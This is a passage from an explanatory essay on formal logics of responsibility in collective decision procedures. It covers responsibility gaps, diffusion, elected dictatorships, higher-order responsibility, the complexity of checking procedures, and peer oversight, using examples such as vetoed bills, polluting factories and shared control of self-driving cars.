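2. Two agents can't force opposite outcomes from the same point, since both might try. As there is no dictator at this point, only one outcome can be forced from it. Suppose that it is yes, and that Alice can force it.
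3. Let Alice take an action that leads only to points from which she can still force yes. From at least one of these points she can't force no, because otherwise this action would already have allowed her to force no. Nobody else can force no from there either, because Alice can force yes.
4. Suppose events take that course, and repeat step 3 until the process ends. The outcome is yes, and nobody could have forced no at any point on the path. Nobody is responsible.

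In the launch procedure, the first step stops at *u*₁, where all three agents can force "no launch". The gap is then the path on which the president refuses.

### The bill that Congress fails to revive

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, also by Naumov and Tao, turns from gaps to diffusion. Its main example is the way the United States passes laws, with Congress treated as a single agent:

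```
n0: Congress decides
├── rejects ──> n1: no law
└── passes ───> n2: the president decides
                ├── signs ───> n3: law
                └── vetoes ──> n4: Congress decides
                               ├── lets the bill die ────> n5: no law
                               └── overrides the veto ───> n6: law
```

Suppose that Congress passes a bill to increase funding for AI research, the president vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. Either could have made the bill law, the president by signing it and Congress by overriding the veto. Both are therefore responsible for its failure, and each can blame the other.

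Congress is responsible for every outcome of this procedure because it can force either one from the start. It can reject the bill, or pass it and override any veto. By Naumov and Tao's own definition, the procedure is an elected dictatorship with Congress as dictator from the first move, although they say in their introduction that it is not. The procedure therefore has no responsibility gap, though it does allow diffusion.

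This result depends on treating Congress as one agent. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so the majority that passed a bill may be unable to save it. If we treat the members as separate agents who vote simultaneously, no single member can force an outcome, and the president alone is responsible for the vetoed bill's failure. If Congress had rejected the bill at the start, nobody would have been responsible.

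Earlier American arrangements avoided one problem or the other. Under the Articles of Confederation, no president could veto bills, so Congress was the only agent and therefore the only one responsible. In ten of the thirteen colonies, by Naumov and Tao's account, a bill needed the support of the assembly, the governor and the king. None of them could ensure from the start that a bill would pass, but each could block it, so all three were responsible for any bill that became law.

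The second theorem concerns procedures in which agents act one at a time and see all earlier moves. If such a procedure never makes two agents responsible for the same outcome, it is an elected dictatorship. If it also has only two agents, one of them is a dictator from the start.

For a decision with two outcomes, consider the last point on any path at which both were still possible. Suppose that Alice moved there and settled the matter as a no. If another of her moves would have settled it as a yes, she was a dictator. Otherwise, a yes was possible only through later choices. Suppose that Bob could have made the last of these, choosing either yes or no. If he had chosen yes, both would have been responsible for it, Alice because she could have settled on no earlier, and Bob because he could have chosen no. To prevent this, Alice must have every such final choice herself. For similar reasons,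 nobody else can be allowed to settle the matter before she does. She could therefore have forced either outcome, which makes her a dictator. Naumov and Tao's own proof is longer and covers any number of outcomes. It reduces each tree to the smallest equivalent tree, in which whoever moves last on any path can choose among all the outcomes.

With two agents, one can think of an elected dictatorship as a contest to become the first dictator. One player has a winning strategy in any finite two-player game where the players take turns, nothing is hidden, and somebody must win. That player can make sure of becoming a dictator and can then force whichever outcome they choose, so they were already a dictator at the start.

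This is avoidable with a third agent. Naumov and Tao imagine a colony whose assembly must send a bill either to the king, who decides whether it becomes law, or to the governor. The governor can forward it to the king or return it to the assembly for a final vote. Whoever makes the final decision is the only one responsible. Nobody is a dictator from the start, because the assembly can't be sure that the governor will return the bill, and the king can't be sure of receiving it.

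Together, the two theorems imply that when agents take turns over a decision with two outcomes, a procedure that never makes two agents responsible always makes exactly one responsible. A procedure without a gap can still allow diffusion, as the one for vetoed bills does.

### Drawing straws

Both theorems assume that agents can see what has already happened. In 2017 an election for a seat on Northumberland County Council in England ended in a tie, and the candidates drew straws. In Naumov and Tao's version, Alice holds a short straw and a long one with only the ends showing, and Bob wins if he picks the long one.

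Suppose Bob picks the short straw. Once Alice had arranged the straws, one of his two choices would have won, so by the definition used so far he is responsible for losing. He is even a dictator, since he could have forced either result. Naumov (2026), in *Responsible Mechanism Design*, calls it counterintuitive to hold Bob responsible for losing and says that when information is hidden, an agent is counterfactually responsible only if it knew which action would prevent the outcome. Bob knew one of the straws would win, but not which.

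Naumov and Tao had already built this condition into their logic of blame. In their example, a truck with failed brakes is approaching a junction. The driver of a car can avoid it by speeding up or by slowing down, depending on the truck's speed, but she doesn't know that speed. She slows down and they collide, although speeding up would have saved her. She isn't blamable for the collision, but a self-driving car that had received the truck's exact speed by radio would be.

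Each play now also includes an initial state α, such as the truck's speed. To be blamable for φ, a group C must have had a combination of actions *s* that would have prevented φ in every initial state the members could not distinguish from the actual one. In symbols, φ must be false in every play (α′, δ′, ω′) where α ∼<sub>C</sub> α′ and *s* =<sub>C</sub> δ′. The same *s* has to prevent φ in all these states, so it is not enough for each state to have a different combination that would have prevented it. The group does not have to know that φ is true. For example, a murderer is blamable for a death even without knowing that the victim died.

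For a group, α ∼<sub>C</sub> α′ means that *no* member can distinguish the two states, so the definition pools what the members know. This can be too harsh on members who cannot communicate. If we count the truck as an agent that knows its own speed, the truck and the driver are blamable as a pair, because the truck knew the speed and the driver could have sped up. They are blamable even if her car had no radio and the truck could not have told her its speed.

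Once responsibility requires knowledge, gap-free procedures and elected dictatorships no longer coincide exactly. Drawing straws is an elected dictatorship if we consider only what Bob could do, but nobody is responsible for the result, because Bob didn't know which straw was which and Alice didn't know which he would pick. For procedures with hidden information, Naumov and Tao define a stricter *epistemic* elected dictatorship and a looser *semi-epistemic* one. Every epistemic elected dictatorship is gap-free, and every gap-free procedure is a semi-epistemic elected dictatorship, but neither converse holds.

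### If only harm counts

Both theorems count responsibility for either outcome. That makes sense for a bill, because people disagree about whether passing it would be good, but it makes less sense for the river. With 10 kg each, both factories are responsible whenever the fish die, so every harm has a responsible agent. Yet there is no dictator, because neither factory can kill the fish alone. The river has a gap by the first theorem's standard only because nobody is responsible when the fish live, and few people will worry about that. In that case, neither factory could have guaranteed the fish's death.

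Naumov counts only undesirable outcomes and so lists the two-key launch as free of responsibility gaps. This restriction matters more for the launch, because people who rely on nuclear weapons to deter an attack may regard a failure to retaliate as a serious harm.

The second theorem also requires both outcomes to count. When the clemency board decides before the governor, at most one of them is responsible if the prisoner stays in prison. But if the board refuses clemency, the resulting path contains no dictator.

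Jiang and Naumov stress that the results about dictatorship hold only for particular classes of procedure, and that many others avoid both gaps and diffusion. However, if agents take turns and see all earlier moves, a designer who wants exactly one responsible agent for each harm still needs an elected dictatorship. Suppose that at some point Alice can force safety, but harm is still possible. She will be responsible for any harm that follows, so the design must not let anyone else force safety later while harm is possible. The others can then never rule out harm, so Alice can force it by not ruling it out herself. Since she can force either outcome, she is a dictator at that point. Every path passes through such a point, a harmful path because somebody is responsible for the harm, and a safe path because somebody's move finally made harm impossible.

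This matters for shared control of vehicles, as in Naumov's example based on the death of Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving vehicle. When an object appears in front of the car, the human driver can stop or pass control to the autopilot. The autopilot can stop or return control, and the driver can then stop or hit the pedestrian. If neither stops, both are responsible for the death. To make only one of them responsible for every possible death, a designer would have to give that one complete control. That one could then hit the pedestrian whatever the other did, so the other would no longer be a safeguard.

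Simultaneous choices give a designer more freedom. Suppose a supervisor can either cancel a manoeuvre or let two pilots carry it out. The pilots each choose left or right without conferring, and they crash if they choose the same side. Only the supervisor can rule out a crash, so only the supervisor is responsible if one happens. But the supervisor can't force a crash, so there is no dictator.

### Other ways to get a single culprit

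Naumov and Tao mention a majority vote by paper ballot as a procedure that avoids diffusion without having a dictator. It does so only because nobody is responsible for any result, as with the panel of three judges.

Mohsen and Naumov imagine three agents who vote unanimously to kill a cat, and expect most people to hold all three responsible. One could justify that judgment with what they call *best-effort responsibility*, the idea behind Duijf and Van De Putte's treatment of committees. Under this definition, anyone who votes to kill the cat is responsible if it dies, because voting to spare it was the safer choice. Killing the cat takes at least two votes, so at least two agents are responsible whenever it dies, and the ballot no longer avoids diffusion.

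The results also change if we count agents who see to an outcome as responsible for it. Naumov calls an agent responsible if it is responsible either counterfactually or for seeing to the outcome. If we apply this definition to both outcomes of the launch procedure, the gap disappears, because a president or officer who refuses sees to it that there is no launch. The procedure still has no dictator, so the first theorem fails for this broader notion of responsibility.

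One could also hold responsible only the agent whose action removed the last possibility of a different outcome. Mohsen and Naumov define seeing to a harm this way, without Shi's further requirement that the agent could have guaranteed the harm all along. They observe that when agents take turns, there can be at most one such agent. If both outcomes were possible at the start, exactly one agent is responsible under any set of rules. But this puts all the responsibility on whoever had the last real choice. Congress alone would be responsible for the failure of the vetoed bill, and the human driver alone for the pedestrian's death, even though the president vetoed the bill and the autopilot could have braked. Agents could escape responsibility by leaving the final decision to somebody else.

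A designer also probably shouldn't always want a single responsible agent. Mohsen and Naumov propose the opposite goal, which they call *peer oversight*. A procedure provides *k*-oversight if, for every harmful outcome, at least *k* agents are counterfactually responsible. Each of those agents could have prevented the harm, so *k*-oversight protects against mistakes or conspiracy by *k* − 1 agents. Mohsen and Naumov compare it to separation of duty in information security, where different users must carry out different steps of a critical process.

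Their formal results cover only agents who take turns, but the same count applies to the launch procedure. Three agents are responsible for any launch, so no two of them can start a nuclear war without the third. After a launch, each could blame the other two, but that drawback is small compared with the benefit of giving three people the power to prevent it.

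## Factories that dump in turn

A designer who can't choose who takes part in a decision can often still choose who acts first. Suppose again that two factories have 20 kg of waste each and that 15 kg kills the fish. If the factories decide simultaneously, nobody is counterfactually responsible for the fish's death. Now let A decide first, and let B see what A did. Jiang and Naumov compare the two procedures:

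| Who dumps | Both decide at once | A decides, then B |
|---|---|---|
| only B | nobody | B |
| only A | nobody | nobody |
| both | nobody | nobody |

If A keeps its waste, B knows that it can save the fish by doing the same, so B is responsible if it dumps. If A dumps, the responsibility gap remains, because A could not have been sure that B would keep its waste, and B could not save the fish once A had dumped.

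Road rules use the same technique. A give-way sign determines which driver must decide after seeing what the other does, and so who is responsible for a crash. Putting choices in order never removes anyone's responsibility, because an action that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did would still prevent it if they acted earlier or later. Ordering can therefore shrink a responsibility gap but can't remove diffusion. With 10 kg each, for example, both factories are responsible for the dead fish whichever goes first.

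Order can also create diffusion. When the three salsa dancers choose their costumes simultaneously, no individual is responsible for the disqualification. When they choose in turn, as Jiang and Naumov show, the result depends on the sequence:

- *Ann, Bob, Charles*: Bob and Charles are both responsible, because each could have matched Ann.
- *Bob, Ann, Charles*: Ann and Charles are both responsible. Ann could have matched Bob, and Charles could then have matched Ann.
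- *Bob, Charles, Ann*: only Ann is responsible. Neither man could be sure of a match before she had chosen, but she could match either of them.

Sometimes more than one agent is responsible whatever order they choose in. Naumov imagines three self-driving cars that collide at a junction if all three slow down or all three keep their speed. If they choose one at a time, the second and third cars are both responsible for a crash, since each could have prevented it by acting differently from the first. Naumov proposes hiding the first car's choice from the second. The second car then doesn't know which action would prevent the crash, and only the third is responsible. But this remedy works by taking away the second car's ability to prevent a crash.

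### Responsibility for a gap

When A dumps its 20 kg before B decides, nobody is responsible for the dead fish. But A could have prevented the fish from dying with nobody responsible. If it had kept its waste, either the fish would have lived or B would have been responsible for killing them. Jiang and Naumov call A *second-order responsible*. The idea comes from Shi, who uses the term *higher-order responsibility* to mean responsibility for facts about who is responsible.

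The definition applies the counterfactual test again, with the gap in place of the harm. Let D mean that the fish die, and let R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub> mean that A and B are responsible for it. The gap is then

G<sub>1</sub> = D ∧ ¬R<sub>A</sub> ∧ ¬R<sub>B</sub>.

An agent is second-order responsible if G<sub>1</sub> is true and the agent had an action that would have made it false whatever the later agents did. If nobody had such an action, there is a second-order gap, and we can then ask who is responsible for that gap.

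For example, if a referee for an academic conference doesn't review an assigned paper, the referee is responsible. If the programme chair never assigned the paper, no referee is responsible, and the chair is second-order responsible. If the chair fell ill and nobody appointed a replacement, there is a second-order gap.

With a third factory, C, the river reaches the third order. Each factory has 20 kg, and they decide in the order A, B, C. The fish die in seven of the eight action profiles:

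1. *Only C dumps.* C could have saved the fish, so C is responsible in the ordinary way. In the other six profiles nobody is, and these form the first-order gap.
2. *A keeps its waste and B dumps.* This covers two profiles, since C may or may not dump. If B had kept its waste, any death would have been C's responsibility. B is therefore second-order responsible.
3. *A dumps.* This covers the remaining four profiles. A could not have ruled out the first-order gap, because B might have dumped next, and after A dumped the later factories could change nothing. Nobody is second-order responsible. But if A had kept its waste, any death would have made C first-order responsible or B second-order responsible. A is therefore third-order responsible.

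Jiang and Naumov see higher-order responsibility as an alternative to blaming groups. Suppose A keeps its waste and B and C dump theirs. After A's choice, the minimal coalition that could have saved the fish consists of B and C, who may then blame each other. Under higher-order responsibility, only B is responsible. C is not, although it also dumped a lethal load, because the fish were already certain to die.

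### Why somebody is always responsible at some order

Jiang and Naumov prove that the three factories are typical. Suppose *n* agents each act once, in a fixed order, and see all earlier choices. If the harm was avoidable at the start and still occurs, at least one agent is responsible for it at some order no higher than *n*. The proof works backwards:

1. Choose any action profile that avoids the harm, and call it the plan.
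2. If everyone before the last agent has followed the plan, the last agent can complete it. That agent is first-order responsible if harm occurs.
3. If everyone before the last two agents has followed the plan, the first of these two can follow it as well. Any later harm would then be the last agent's responsibility. So if harm occurs and nobody is first-order responsible, the second-to-last agent is second-order responsible.
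4. Each step back through the sequence adds one order. The first agent can always follow the plan, and so is responsible at order *n* if nobody is responsible at a lower one.

Three factories do not always require a third order of responsibility. If A has 20 kg to dump and B and C have 10 kg each, A is second-order responsible whenever it dumps. If only B and C dump, both are first-order responsible.

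Shi had proved a similar result for trees in which the same agent may act several times, but with a much higher limit. In a tree with *N* end points, no gap remains at order *N* − 1, which for the three factories is the seventh order instead of the third. Shi also showed that no fixed order is enough for every procedure.

These results require agents to see what others have done. If two factories with 20 kg each decide simultaneously, neither can rule out the first-order gap, because the other may dump. The second-order gap and all later ones are therefore the same as the first. Shi and Naumov find more generally that when agents can't see earlier choices, gaps may persist no matter how high the order.

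### Whether responsibility for a gap is responsibility for the harm

Jiang and Naumov describe factory A as second-order responsible "for the death of the fish", but they also explain second-order responsibility as responsibility for something different, the fact that nobody is accountable.

The difference is easy to overlook in the river example because A did kill the fish. Shi's definition of seeing to it already makes A, the first factory to dump, responsible for the death, without higher orders. The term "third-order" can also mislead, because it suggests a remote connection with the harm, when A is third-order responsible only because two other factories had yet to act.

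In the Montana clemency case, a responsibility gap arises if the legislature rejects the bill that would let the governor act alone and the board then denies Barry Beach's petition. According to Shi, the legislature and the board are both responsible for the gap. If the legislature had passed the bill or the board had recommended clemency, the governor would have been responsible for a refusal. Second-order responsibility does not distinguish between the two bodies, even though the board's denial kept Beach in prison, whereas he could still have gone free after the legislature's vote.

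An agent can even become second-order responsible by choosing the safer option. Suppose a hospital manager can leave a risky decision to one careless doctor or to three careful ones who vote by secret ballot. She chooses the three, and they unanimously make a fatal mistake. No doctor could have prevented it alone, so there is a responsibility gap. The manager could have avoided the gap by giving the decision to the careless doctor, who would then have been responsible for any death. She is therefore second-order responsible, although she did what was most likely to save the patient.

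Another example from Shi supports the same conclusion. If the board recommends clemency and the governor refuses, the board is counterfactually responsible for the *governor's being responsible* for Beach's imprisonment, because it could have denied the petition itself. Shi suggests that such nested responsibility matters when the person directly responsible is a child, whose guardians may be held responsible instead. But nobody would blame the board for keeping Beach in prison, since it tried to free him.

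Holding an agent responsible for a harm that someone else brings about requires a different condition. Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, argues that it is enough to intentionally create the conditions for the other person's action in a way that causes it. On this view, legislators who rejected the bill so that the board could keep Beach in prison might be fully to blame for the board's denial. Legislators who rejected it because they thought governors should not have so much power would not be to blame in this way, although both groups are equally responsible for the gap. People with second-order responsibility could therefore have made the procedure more accountable, and it is reasonable to criticise them for not doing so, but blaming them for the harm requires a further argument.

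### How hard it is to check a procedure

Given the whole tree, Shi can find every outcome where a statement about responsibility is true. The time this takes is proportional to the length of the statement multiplied by the number of points in the tree, so small procedures are easy to check. But the tree doubles in size with each additional factory. Thirty factories that each decide whether to dump have more than a billion action profiles, while a one-line formula can describe when the fish die: "factory 1 dumps, or factory 2 dumps", and so on. Computer scientists measure difficulty relative to the length of the description, so a search that is quick relative to a huge tree is very slow relative to a short formula.

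Jiang and Naumov determined how hard it is to check whether a procedure described by formulas is free of gaps or of diffusion. They used the classes Π<sub>2</sub>, Π<sub>3</sub> and so on, where the number is how many alternating layers of "for every" and "there is" a question has, starting with "for every". A procedure is free of gaps if, *for every* harmful profile, *there is* an agent with an action that, *for every* combination of later choices, would have prevented the harm. This condition has three layers, which puts it in Π<sub>3</sub>. A procedure is free of diffusion if, *for every* harmful profile and every pair of alternative actions by two agents, *there are* later choices under which at least one of the alternatives fails. This condition has two layers, which puts it in Π<sub>2</sub>.

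| Property to check | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| no diffusion | Π<sub>2</sub>-complete |
| no gap | Π<sub>3</sub>-complete |
| neither diffusion nor a gap | Π<sub>2</sub>-complete |
| somebody responsible at order *d* or lower | Π<sub>2*d*+1</sub>-complete |

"Complete" means the question is as hard as any in its class. The last row comes from Jiang and Naumov's work on higher orders. Each further order of responsibility adds two layers, so allowing second-order responsibility raises the difficulty from Π<sub>3</sub> to Π<sub>5</sub>.

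Surprisingly, checking for both defects is easier than checking for gaps alone, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that the complexity classes really differ. This is because exactly one agent must be responsible for each harm. Once an agent has had the power to guarantee safety, no later agent may also be responsible, so that agent's choice must settle whether harm occurs. To check whether an action guarantees safety, it is then enough to find one safe outcome that could follow it, so the condition no longer needs its last "for every".

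These results concern the worst case, so a particular procedure may still be easy to check, but they count against designing procedures by guessing and testing. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (2025) takes another approach for agents who act simultaneously. It translates the search for laws that leave no gap and contain no unnecessary restrictions into vertex cover, the problem of choosing points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them. Vertex cover is also hard, but known methods find approximate solutions.

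### Oversight by peers

Mohsen and Naumov keep the order of decisions and change who controls each one. They aim for *k*-oversight, which requires at least *k* agents to be counterfactually responsible for every harm.

In their example of the three lakes, two loads in the same lake kill its fish. Factory F1 borders lakes X and Y, F2 borders Y and Z, and F3 borders Z and X. The factories now dump one load each, in the order F1, F2, F3. If F1 dumps in X and F2 in Y, F3 can save all the fish by dumping in Z, and is responsible if it doesn't. But if F1 dumps in X and F2 in Z, F3 has to add a second load to one of those lakes, and nobody is responsible. Nobody is responsible in four of the six harmful profiles.

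The gap disappears if one company controls F2 and F3, because that company can always respond to F1 by using the other two lakes and is therefore responsible for any deaths. Putting one company in charge of F1 and F2 doesn't help, because F3 can still ruin its plans. No division of control makes two-oversight possible here, because one bad choice by F2 is enough to make the deaths inevitable.

The second example has six factories, with F4, F5 and F6 bordering the same lakes as F1, F2 and F3 respectively. It now takes four loads to kill the fish in a lake. A company first lets one AI agent decide for all six factories. That agent can spread the waste evenly, so it is responsible if any fish die. Since AI agents can be unreliable, the company replaces it with three agents. The first controls F1 and F4, the second F2 and F5, and the third F3 and F6.

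At least two agents are now responsible if fish die. After the first three factories have dumped, either each lake has one load or one lake has two. In the first case, no lake can reach four loads, because only two of the remaining factories border it. In the second, the fish in the lake with two loads die only if both remaining factories on its shore dump into it. Different agents control those two factories, and either agent could have chosen another lake.

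Two agents can achieve the same result if one controls F1 to F3 and the other controls F4 to F6. Either can guarantee safety by putting one load in each lake, since the other can then add at most two loads to any lake. Mohsen and Naumov prove the general result that if some division of control among any number of agents provides *k*-oversight, then some division among only *k* agents does too.

The proof gives each point in the procedure a number, roughly the number of mistakes still needed to make harm inevitable. One move can lower the number by at most one, and there is always a move that doesn't lower it. If the number is at least *k* at the start, the proof has agent 1 decide at every point numbered 1, agent 2 at every point numbered 2, and so on up to *k*. Each agent can keep the number from falling at the points it controls, so harm requires a mistake by every one of these agents.

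The six factories could also have three-oversight. Suppose one agent controls F1 to F3 and three others control F4, F5 and F6. If fish die, the first agent is responsible, and so are the two whose factories could have spared the lake. By the theorem, three agents are enough for three-oversight. But the construction assigns agents to points in the tree rather than to factories, so which agent decides for F5 may depend on what the earlier factories did. Software could easily be set up this way, but the arrangement would be awkward for companies that own their factories.

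Mohsen and Naumov also give an algorithm that finds such a division, or shows that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the procedure. This doesn't conflict with the hardness results, because the algorithm takes the full diagram of the procedure as its input, and for the six factories that diagram already has 64 end points.

### Diffusion or oversight

Two-oversight requires diffusion of responsibility, which Jiang and Naumov count as a defect because it can lead to a circle of blame and to the bystander effect. Pavel Naumov, who co-wrote both works, has also proposed a redesign that removes such overlap. For the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg, he suggests letting only the human decide when to take over from the autopilot. The human would then be solely responsible for a collision after the handover, which is worse by the standard of peer oversight.

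The bystander objection assumes that people take less care when others could also prevent the harm. Whether that outweighs the benefit of a second safeguard depends on how much less care they take. Suppose an agent acting alone prevents the harm with probability *q*, and each of two agents does so independently with probability *p*. Two agents are safer than one if (1 − *p*)² is less than 1 − *q*. If *q* is 0.9, *p* only has to exceed about 0.68. At the rates in Darley and Latané's seizure experiment, the reduced care and the benefit of extra listeners would roughly cancel out if the listeners acted independently.

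Mohsen and Naumov's case for overlap depends on the agents not failing together. Three AI agents built on the same model might all make the same mistake, and then three-oversight would offer little more protection than one agent. The definition counts the agents who could have prevented the harm, regardless of how likely they were to do so.

The worry about a circle of blame assumes that, once the harm is done, a culprit can escape responsibility by pointing to another, or at least make it harder to hold anyone to account. That can happen in practice, but rules such as joint and several liability can prevent it.

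Even someone who prefers a single responsible agent for minor failures may want several for a disaster. Mohsen and Naumov suggest that the required number of responsible agents could rise with the severity of the harm.
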